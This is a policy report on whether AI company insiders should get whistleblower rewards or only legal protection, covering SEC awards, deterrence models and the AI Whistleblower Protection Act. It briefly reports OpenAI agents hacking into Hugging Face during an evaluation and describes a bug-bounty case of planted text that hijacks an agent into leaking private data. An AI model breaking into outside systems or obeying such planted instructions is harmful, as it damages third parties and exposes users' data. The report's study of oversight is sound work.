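# Whistleblower rewards for employees of AI companies, and whether the promises can be trusted

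## What AI company insiders know, and what a reward would have to outweigh

A whistleblower reward programme is a standing offer to pay people for information about wrongdoing if the information meets published conditions. Several US agencies run such programmes for financial fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began its own in 2012. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had by then awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people. Some people want a similar offer for AI company employees who see a safety problem before anyone outside can. As of November 2026 nobody appears to run one for AI safety, so people debating the idea have to reason from fraud enforcement and a few public disputes between AI companies and their staff.

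In this debate, an insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer with non-public knowledge of its work. The debate focuses mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A tip is information about suspected wrongdoing that someone gives to an authority or another outside recipient.

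### What only insiders can see

An outsider who questions a released model can't learn whether the company skipped a safety test to meet a launch date, whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or whether an unreleased system did something alarming that nobody announced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It lists safety and security practices and testing before release among the subjects about which the public lacks information.

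Bullock and Arnold list other ways for governments to learn what AI companies are doing, including safety evaluations before release, third-party audits, registration rules and incident reports. In mid-2025 they judged that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. California passed a transparency law for frontier developers that September. Bullock and Arnold argue that governments would still need insiders even under thorough regulation, since securities trading is heavily regulated and the SEC still pays for tips.

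In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches) had hacked into Hugging Face, a software company. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The outside inquiry needed the company's permission and an employee's help. OpenAI has since dismissed Korbak, for reasons that he and the company dispute. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had spotted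 the danger beforehand and warned a government body. They find it unclear whether US law would have protected that person.

Bullock and Arnold describe a harder case, also imaginary. A company trains a new model that beats its rivals. A routine internal evaluation shows that the model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. Nobody outside the company would know there was anything to ask about. A creative prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold say it is highly uncertain whether the conduct is illegal.

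### Rewards, protection, lawsuits and bug bounties

Reward programmes differ in how they set the sum. A percentage award is a share of the money an authority collects from the wrongdoer, so it requires a sanction, meaning a fine, penalty or other payment the authority imposes. A fixed award is an amount or range that the payer announces beforehand, and it doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

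Anti-retaliation protection bans employers from punishing people for reporting and provides remedies to those who are punished. Unlike a reward, it gives nothing to a person whose tip succeeds and whose employer doesn't retaliate. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is one such bill, and it was still pending in Congress in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

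A qui tam action is a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds. That person becomes a party with a case to run, whereas someone who applies to a reward programme submits a tip and waits for an agency to pursue it.

Bug bounties are easy to confuse with rewards for insiders now that OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened on 25 March 2026 alongside its older Security Bug Bounty. One example of what qualifies, according to OpenAI (2026), is text that an attacker plants to hijack somebody's AI agent and make it leak private data, provided the attack works at least half the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that the fault must be in an active product and have a clear remedy. OpenAI gives the programme's purpose as "to reward for bug fixes". The security programme had paid for 409 vulnerabilities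 between April 2023 and the safety programme's launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Its top payout is now $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

OpenAI's list of qualifying problems includes nothing about the company's own conduct. An engineer who knows that a manager cut a test short has no product fault to reproduce or patch to suggest. OpenAI pays for bugs because it would rather a friendly researcher found them than an attacker, but it has no comparable reason to pay for evidence against itself.

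### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The best-documented case of what an AI insider may have to risk dates from spring 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted him among eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left the company.

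OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story and had seen the document. She said that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it.

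People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company shares or share rights they had already earned. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a tech worker's pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual". Some departing employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's account of the documents that Vox obtained.

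Kokotajlo refused. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity amounted to about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He explained that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Even after refusing, he still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

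Vox published its story on 17 May, and OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents, reportedly signed by Altman, that contained clawback provisions. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", CNBC reported. The company also promised to release them from non-disparagement clauses unless the clause bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees.

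OpenAI says that neither Kokotajlo nor anyone else lost shares, though some retellings say he forfeited his. Yet AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, so the possibility of a loss seems to have been enough to persuade most departing employees. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, and that any frontier developer could propose similar terms again. The open question is whether OpenAI had made what economists call a credible commitment, which is a promise that the promisor cannot easily break, or would lose by breaking, once it has what it wanted. An insider waiting for a reward has to ask the same question about whoever offers it.

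On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to share it with governments. They wrote that confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that may be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it covers illegal acts and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

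They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay
- an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

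Money for whistleblowers was not on the list.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was unimpressed by the letter for a different reason: the signatories made few specific charges. In the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might explain how little they said. In June 2024, nobody outside the companies could tell whether the 13 had little to report or were not free to say more.

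### The insider's decision

The episode suggests a rough way to set out what an insider weighs. The inequality below is a simplification devised here for that purpose, with no claim to be an established model. An insider reports if

**a × M + p × d × R > C**

Here *a* is the chance that the report leads to action, such as an investigation or a delayed release, and *M* is the monetary value the insider puts on that action. For someone who fears a catastrophe, *M* may be enormous, but a large *M* matters little if *a* is close to zero. An offer of cash may also change *M*. Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when an offer of money for an act weakens the moral motive for doing it.

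*R* is the reward and *p* the chance of being paid. A percentage award is paid only if an authority takes up the tip, imposes a sanction, collects the money and agrees that the insider earned a share. If the award is discretionary, the payer may refuse it to an insider who has met the published conditions. *p* is also tied to *a*. Where the conduct breaks no law, an authority is less likely to act and has no penalty to share, so both terms on the left shrink.

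The discount for waiting is *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the delay grows. US programmes generally pay only after a case has ended for good, often years later, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). The Justice Department programme it describes, announced in October 2026, pays when prosecutors file charges. That brings *d* much closer to 1, but the programme pays only $10,000 to $30,000 and covers fraud in health care and federal benefits.

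*C* is the personal cost: the job, unvested and perhaps vested equity, lawyers' fees, and a reputation among future employers. It includes a lawsuit even if the company would lose, because the threat of one can be enough to keep people quiet, as Bullock and Arnold point out.

Suppose a whistleblower has a 30% chance of receiving a $1 million award after five years, and the yearly discount rate is 8%. Then *d* is about 0.68, and the award's present expected value, *p* × *d* × *R*, is roughly $204,000. On the same terms, the award alone would have to be about $8.3 million to offset a certain loss of $1.7 million, the low estimate for Kokotajlo's equity.

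Even that calculation overstates the reward's value, because it values a gamble at its average, and most people would accept less in exchange for certainty. Suppose an insider has savings of $500,000 and feels every doubling of wealth as an equal gain, which economists represent with a logarithm. Winning the million would triple this person's wealth. A 30% chance of winning it is worth as much to them as a sure $500,000 × (3^0.3 − 1), or about $195,000, compared with an average of $300,000. The five-year wait reduces that value further. Risk aversion also increases *C*, because a small chance of losing most of a family's savings matters more to people than the average loss suggests.

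Kokotajlo faced a large possible *C* with *R* at zero, and he refused to sign anyway. His case fits the inequality only loosely, because he was preserving his option to speak and had not yet reported anything. Still, it is evidence that the moral term is enough for some people. A reward could matter to colleagues who share his worry but cannot afford the loss. There are three main positions on what to offer them. Supporters of percentage awards would give the insider a share of whatever an authority collects from the company, as the SEC does for securities fraud. Others would reduce *C* by outlawing retaliation, without paying for tips. A third group favours fixed awards from money set aside before any tip arrives, which gives up the chance of a very large *R* in the hope of a higher *p* and a shorter wait.

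## The case for paying insiders a share of the penalty

A percentage award grows with the size of the penalty, and the government can fund it from what the offending company pays. Supporters want to use such awards to give AI insiders a financial reason to speak up.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a single office for the whole AI industry that would take in tips, investigate them and pay successful whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting sanction. The argument draws on 30 well-known whistleblowing cases, economic theory and the SEC's record. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), whose approach they describe as more theoretical than theirs.

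*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends federal protections and rewards for employees of frontier developers, though it doesn't specify a percentage. The recommendation supports its proposal for approval regulation, under which a company could not deploy a frontier model until a regulator had certified it, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. A company could cheat by copying a model as soon as its supervised training ended and using the copy internally, where no regulator would see it. *Certified Safe* rates unsanctioned deployment a "deep" challenge, meaning that approval regulation needs significant further work on the problem to succeed. It proposes the protections and rewards as part of the solution.

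*Certified Safe* uses Volkswagen as its cautionary example. The company put devices in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions from supervisors and told regulators about the devices. The case is good evidence that an insider can end a deception, but weaker evidence for paying insiders, since *Certified Safe* mentions no reward in its account.

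Approval regulation would also create the legal violation that a percentage award requires. Under a certification law, secret deployment would be an offence for which a regulator could fine the company.

### How the SEC programme works

Beri and Baker take the SEC programme as their main model. Congress ordered it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The programme is one of four main US reward programmes, according to National Law Review's *Whistleblower Rewards for Reporting Wrongdoing*. The others cover commodities trading, tax, and fraud against the government.

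A whistleblower has to give the SEC original information, meaning that it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it. The person doesn't have to work for the company. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, someone can file a tip based on public data if the analysis is original. The report must also be voluntary, which broadly means that the whistleblower sends it before investigators ask for it. A whistleblower can file anonymously through a lawyer but must reveal their name before collecting an award.

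After that, the SEC controls the case. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) calls this a "cash-for-information" model, because the regulator alone decides whether to act on the information. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, whistleblowers can bring qui tam lawsuits themselves. They get 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

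The SEC can make an award only if its action leads to sanctions above $1 million. It then owes the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If the SEC orders a company to pay $20 million but collects only $12 million, the award is between $1.2 million and $3.6 million.

On the assumptions used earlier, an award would have to be about $8.3 million to offset the certain loss of Kokotajlo's equity at its low estimate. To pay that much, the SEC would have to collect about $28 million if the insider's share were 30%, or $83 million if it were 10%.

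*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati 2018) describes how the SEC chooses a percentage within the range. The SEC raises the percentage if the information was significant, if the whistleblower helped with the investigation, or if they used the company's own compliance system. It may also pay more for "unique hardships" the whistleblower suffered because of the report. Another reason for a higher percentage is a strong SEC interest in enforcement, and here the SEC may consider how large a reward it would need to offer to attract good information when sanctions are likely to be small. It lowers the percentage if the whistleblower took part in the violation, delayed unreasonably, or obstructed the company's internal checks.

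The money comes from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up in the same law. The SEC can therefore pay a whistleblower without reducing compensation for harmed investors.

Supporters consider the 10% minimum as important as the 30% maximum. A Senate committee called the minimum payout the "critical component" of the programme because it gives people something to count on when deciding whether to take an enormous risk. Congress had made a similar change at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, in 2006. Until then, IRS rewards were discretionary and capped at 15% of the proceeds. The new law made them mandatory, set them at 15% to 30%, and let whistleblowers appeal the amount. *The Importance of Rewards*, by the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, likewise argues that the best laws guarantee whistleblowers a percentage.

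### How large a reward needs to be

Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told US authorities how the Swiss bank helped rich Americans evade tax. Prosecutors charged him for his own part in the scheme, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Five weeks after his release to a halfway house in August 2012, his lawyer brought him a cheque from the IRS for $104 million. His information had helped the IRS collect more than $5 billion. The law gave no way to judge whether $104 million was a sensible price or whether a tenth of it would have been enough.

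Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, set out to answer that kind of question, and his 2018 article applies the theory to the IRS and the SEC. He looks for the smallest reward that would stop a company from breaking the law in the first place. A company gains *g* by breaking the law and pays a sanction *s* if an authority acts on a report. An employee decides whether to report by comparing the expected reward with a personal cost *C*. Because investigators make mistakes, a true report leads to a sanction with probability *t*, and a false report with a smaller probability *f*. The likelihood that an employee reports is a function *w*, which rises with the expected reward and falls with *C*. In slightly simplified notation, the smallest deterring reward *R* satisfies

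**t × w(tR, C) − f × w(fR, C) = g ÷ s**

The first term on the left is the chance that a guilty company pays the sanction, and the second is the chance that an innocent one does. Only the difference between them deters violations, since a company that expects a fine whatever it does has no reason to obey. The right-hand side is the gain from the violation divided by the sanction.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a violation brings a company $20 million and the sanction is $100 million. A true report succeeds half the time and a false one 5% of the time. Reporting costs the employee $1 million. For every $100,000 by which the expected reward exceeds that cost, the chance of a report rises by one percentage point. A $10 million reward is then worth an expected $5 million to an honest employee, who has a 40% chance of reporting. The company faces a 20% chance of a $100 million sanction, an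 expected loss of $20 million, which equals its gain. The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Smallest deterring reward | Share of the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | 10% |
| Personal cost doubles to $2 million | $12 million | 12% |
| A true report succeeds 40% of the time | $15 million | 15% |
| A false report succeeds 20% of the time | about $11 million | about 11% |
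| Gain doubles to $40 million | $18 million | 18% |
| Sanction halves to $50 million | $18 million | 36% |

The last row shows a weakness of percentage awards. A smaller sanction reduces the employee's award but increases the reward needed to deter the company. A 30% award on $50 million is $15 million, which is too little. If the sanction fell below $40 million, no reward would be enough, because even if the employee were certain to report, the company would be sanctioned only half the time and would still expect a net gain.

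Givati finds a version of this in US tax law. The penalty is 75% of the unpaid tax for fraud and 20% for negligence. If the sanction includes the unpaid tax as well as the penalty, the ratio of gain to sanction is 0.57 for fraud and 0.83 for negligence. Other things being equal, a tip about the less serious offence therefore deserves the larger relative reward.

The theory also implies that two people should sometimes get different sums for the same information. Givati would pay more to a young employee at a start-up, who has a whole career to lose, than to an older one about to retire from a car manufacturer. He would also pay more to whistleblowers in the diamond trade, where dealers all know one another and can jointly shut a person out. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as similarly tight-knit. Givati finds that the SEC's rules consider only one factor from his theory, the personal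 harm to the whistleblower, through the provision on hardships. The rules leave out the violator's gain and the chance that a true or false report would have succeeded.

The chance that a true report leads to a sanction can change while the rules stay the same. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, published by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton in March 2026, reported reduced SEC enforcement activity and lower awards. If less enforcement means that fewer true reports lead to a sanction, then under Givati's theory rewards must be larger to keep the same deterrence.

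False reports limit how large the reward should be. In the table's fourth row, an innocent company has about a 2.4% chance of paying $100 million. Givati weighs the social harm of such mistakes against the harm that the reward prevents. As the personal cost or the risk of false reports rises, the best reward at first rises too, but a larger reward also attracts more false reports. Past some point the mistakes do more harm than the violations, and the best reward is none. He therefore calls the relationship between personal cost and the best reward nonmonotonic. For AI, much depends on the harm at stake, and someone who thinks a hidden safety failure could kill many people should accept many wrongful fines to prevent it.

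Supporters of rewards think the risk of successful false reports is small. The National Whistleblower Center argues that false reports are rare because nobody gets paid until a prosecutor has checked the information and used it to win. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, also write that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes. In their model, severe retaliation calls for both larger rewards and tougher penalties for lying. Beri and Baker add that large numbers of bad tips weaken deterrence only if investigators act on them.

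Givati models an employee who cares about money and personal cost but has no moral motive. Beri and Baker consider this a significant limitation of such models, because the best policy depends on why people report.

### Why the reward must stay below the sanction

Beri and Baker's one firm limit on the reward is that it must be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise an employee and a company could stage a violation together and split the profit.

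Setting the reward at a percentage of the penalty below 100 stops a company and an employee from staging a violation to collect more than the company pays, whatever the size of the case. Suppose instead that the penalty for skipping a required safety test is $10 million and the reward for reporting it is $12 million. The company and an employee could agree that the company will skip the test and the employee will report it. The company would pay $10 million, and the employee would collect $12 million and secretly pass $11 million back. Each would be $1 million better off, and the company would also keep whatever it saved by skipping the test. With a 30% award, the employee would collect only $3 million, so the company would still lose $7 million on the penalty even if the employee handed over the whole award.

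A reward set as a share of the penalty leaves room for the company to buy the employee's silence. If exposure would cost the company $10 million and bring the employee $3 million, both do better if the company pays the employee $5 million to stay quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements worked on a similar principle, tying vested equity to silence. A higher percentage makes silence more expensive to buy, and a company with a dozen employees who know the secret would have to pay all of them. Schneier on Security raises the possibility that firms specialising in whistleblower tips could approach a company directly and offer to drop their research for a "kill fee".

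Very large awards can also discourage employees from raising concerns internally. An employee who warns a manager may persuade the company to stop, which leaves no violation to report and no reward. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an economic model in which some employees still go to the manager when the reward is moderate, because they would rather avoid the personal losses of reporting to an outside authority. Once the reward in the model passes a certain size, most of them stop reporting internally. This effect could do more damage in AI safety than in fraud, since an engineer who gets a dangerous release delayed may prevent the harm altogether, while a fine generally comes afterward. The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to report internally first, but the higher percentage for using a company's compliance system gives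 them some reason to.

Employers may also change whom they hire. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) models companies that choose between applicants partly by how likely each is to become a whistleblower, and lose some productivity as a result. An AI company that reasoned this way might turn down the applicants who worry most about safety. It would then have fewer employees who could recognise a problem and would be inclined to report it.

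### What Beri and Baker would build for AI

Beri and Baker apply Givati's theory to AI and conclude that the SEC's awards of 10% to 30% of collected sanctions may be too low. A company, or even a state, could gain a great deal from breaking a rule that slows its AI development. AI whistleblowers could also lose more than most people in finance do. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million as an indication of what top AI staff can earn. At the SEC's maximum of 30%, a $100 million award would require about $333 million in collected sanctions.

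Wrongdoers may also retaliate harder when more is at stake, and gossip spreads quickly in a small industry. National Law Review's *Will the SEC's Proposed Whistleblower Rules Undermine the Deterrent Effect* reports a similar argument from Senator Charles Grassley, who opposed a proposal to let the SEC reduce awards for being too large. He quoted the SEC inspector general's finding that high rewards may make up for the professional and social penalties whistleblowers face. Grassley has since introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Bullock and Arnold support.

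Beri and Baker see no need for a rate higher than the SEC's if sanctions are large enough for the SEC's percentages to produce adequate rewards. They also want sanctions to grow with what a company expects to gain from the violation. Without that, raising the percentage has a limited effect. Even 60% of a $1 million fine is only $600,000, about a third of the low estimate of Kokotajlo's equity. They would also consider different terms for people such as auditors, who already have strong reasons to find and report wrongdoing.

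The rest of their design is meant to get people to trust the office. They want the government to ban retaliation and, ideally, to look for violations without waiting for complaints. They suggest witness protection for whistleblowers who receive threats of violence. They also want people to be able to submit tips anonymously, either through a lawyer, as at the SEC, or on a secure online platform, and they want the office to protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers.

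The office would also need enough staff to read the tips it receives. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that it has 30 to 50 people to sort tips. A true tip that nobody reads lowers the chance of payment for everyone who might come forward later. According to Schneier on Security, AI will probably make the problem worse, because people will be able to search large collections of documents with software and file more tips with almost no effort. Companies could use the same tools to file complaints about their competitors in bulk. An AI office might face this early because frontier developers watch each other closely.

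Employees also have to know that the office exists. The whistleblower programmes at the SEC and its counterpart for commodities trading started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them. Beri and Baker suggest press releases, mandatory training inside companies, and public endorsements from officials and industry leaders.

Beri and Baker's most distinctive proposal is an advice body for people who haven't yet decided to report. An accountant can usually tell that invented revenue is illegal, but an AI researcher may find it much harder to know whether an unreleased model counts as high-risk under a new regulation, or whether a disappointing test result is a violation. The advice body would tell people whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a rule. It would also help them through the process, since Beri and Baker think many whistleblowers are under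 severe stress and make worse decisions because of it.

Beri and Baker warn policymakers against introducing all of this at full strength at once. Very high sanctions and very generous rewards could make AI companies more resistant to other regulation. A company might argue that it shouldn't have to accept audits when its own staff already have millions of dollars to gain by reporting it. Beri and Baker think it may be better, depending on the industry and the political situation, to begin with a few laws and widen the programme gradually. But insiders whose evidence falls outside those first few laws would then get no reward.

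### Smuggled chips and broken treaties

Beri and Baker also propose using rewards outside AI companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved many across the border. A reward programme could bring cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. The likely whistleblower is a clerk at a chip distributor or an engineer at an overseas data centre. For people abroad, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreigners who help with criminal investigations. The percentage model fits this case fairly well, because the restrictions are already law and an offending company can be made to pay a penalty.

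They also see a use for whistleblower rewards in international agreements on AI. If several countries agreed to slow down the training of more capable models, each could gain by continuing in secret while the others kept their word. An international whistleblower programme would make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. But a percentage award depends on somebody being able to collect the penalty, and few governments would pay a fine for a treaty they had deliberately broken. The money would probably have to come from the other parties to the agreement. An engineer who exposed a secret government project might also care more about getting a visa and witness protection than about the size of the award.

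## The case for protecting insiders without paying them

A percentage award offers nothing to an insider who reports something legal. Anti-retaliation protection can cover that person, because a court can order a company to rehire an engineer even if no authority fines the company. Supporters of protection alone would leave the reward *R* at zero and use the law to reduce the personal cost *C*. An insider would then report if *a* × *M*, the value they put on the action their report might bring, is greater than what they still stand to lose.

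### Why protection might be enough

The best-known AI insiders spoke up without any offer of money. Kokotajlo put most of his family's net worth at risk, and the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for safe ways to report. If most potential whistleblowers resemble them, the main obstacle is what they stand to lose by reporting, and a ban on retaliation directly reduces that. A reward might discourage some of these people if payment crowds out their moral motive.

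Known whistleblowers are a biased sample, though. Nobody was offering to pay AI insiders for safety reports, so the only ones who came forward were those willing to do it for nothing. Engineers who saw the same things but kept quiet because they needed their salaries don't appear in any case study, so we can't learn from the public cases how many of them there are.

A stronger argument is that some dangers are lawful. If no law forbids releasing the dangerous model in Bullock and Arnold's imaginary case, an employee who reports the danger can't earn a percentage award. Congress could still protect that employee by adding serious dangers to the list of things people may report.

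Protecting insiders also requires fewer new rules and institutions than paying them. To pay people a percentage of fines for AI safety tips, a government needs safety rules, a regulator to enforce them and fines large enough to share. A ban on retaliation needs a definition of what people may report and somewhere for them to complain. The US Labor Department already handles such complaints under other whistleblower laws.

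A Utah bill shows the risk of tying protection to wider regulation. It would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but also required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told a Utah Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill, including the right to sue, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

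The promise of protection is also easier to enforce than the promise of a discretionary award. An employee with a legal right against retaliation can sue the employer, which has to pay if it loses, but an agency can refuse a discretionary award without breaking any law.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the main US federal proposal for protecting insiders without paying them. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in the Senate as S.1792, and the House version is H.R.3460.

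The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays someone for work, so it would protect both an engineer at OpenAI and a hospital employee who reports illegal use of AI.

People could report two kinds of problem. The bill calls the first an "AI violation", which can mean either of two things:

- a breach of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
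- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The other is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who finds that a thief could copy a leading model's weights could report it without having to name a law the company had broken.

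The bill protects an employee who reports conduct that he or she "reasonably believes" to be a violation or vulnerability, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Employees can report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. They can also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or stop the problem. The bill separately protects people who start, assist or testify in an official investigation. It doesn't mention journalists or outside researchers.

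Employers could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected report. The ban would also cover the terms of "post-employment", which matters because AI companies have some control over former employees' shares.

A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The complaint would follow an existing procedure for aviation whistleblowers, under which the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the Secretary hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee didn't cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

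The bill's six-year time limit, which Legal 500 highlights, applies to the court case. The aviation procedure gives people 90 days to make the initial complaint, and the bill doesn't expressly change this. On a plain reading, someone who waited a year to complain could be barred from both the complaint and the court case.

An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

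Even so, the bill would have done little for Kokotajlo in 2024, because he had not yet reported anything to a regulator and wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. It would stop a company from using a contract to remove someone's protection for reporting to Congress, but it would not ban agreements that forbid public criticism.

The bill contains no financial awards. Legal 500 attributes this to the bill's purpose, which is to shield employees from retaliation, much as an older law shields federal civil servants. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Sen. Chuck Grassley's office similarly says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from contacting the government. Supporters of the bill don't necessarily oppose rewards. The National Whistleblower Center backs it and argues elsewhere for awards of a guaranteed percentage.

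Some AI insiders might qualify for rewards under other laws. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which could apply if a company defrauded the government, for instance by exaggerating what its AI product does. Such a case would depend on fraud, so an insider who reported a dangerous model that the company had described honestly would not qualify.

### Gaps in the bill

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to pass the bill but recommend a long list of amendments. They wrote the analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

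Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" regardless of how anyone responded to it. Under the AI bill, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection. In Bullock and Arnold's case, the company did add safeguards, which its lawyers would call an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues think the wording requires a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. That may overstate the burden, because a reasonable belief would be enough for each. But an employee deciding whether to report would still have to guess what a court would consider "appropriate", which the bill doesn't define.

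The first part of the definition covers only federal law, although states have moved faster than Congress. The federal bill might not protect a researcher who told a regulator that a company was breaking California's frontier safety law. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws, and would also protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

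Outside evaluators are also left out. Researchers at independent organisations test models before release and may see a company report the results selectively. They often work under a partnership with the developer, so the developer neither employs nor pays them. METR's staff were in a similar position when they examined OpenAI's records in 2026. Gitau and colleagues want to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

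For many employees the largest uncertainty is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. That leaves roughly $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $480,000 to $624,000. That is close to the engineer's ordinary pay for the year, so the doubling might only make up for the excluded equity. If the court included equity, the figure would be about $1.1 million. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets people recover lost shares, but they want that made explicit because there is little case law on unvested equity and it is contested.

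They also suggest letting a successful whistleblower's shares vest early, and compare the resulting incentive to the SEC's awards. This remedy would work somewhat like a reward, but only people who had suffered retaliation could get it.

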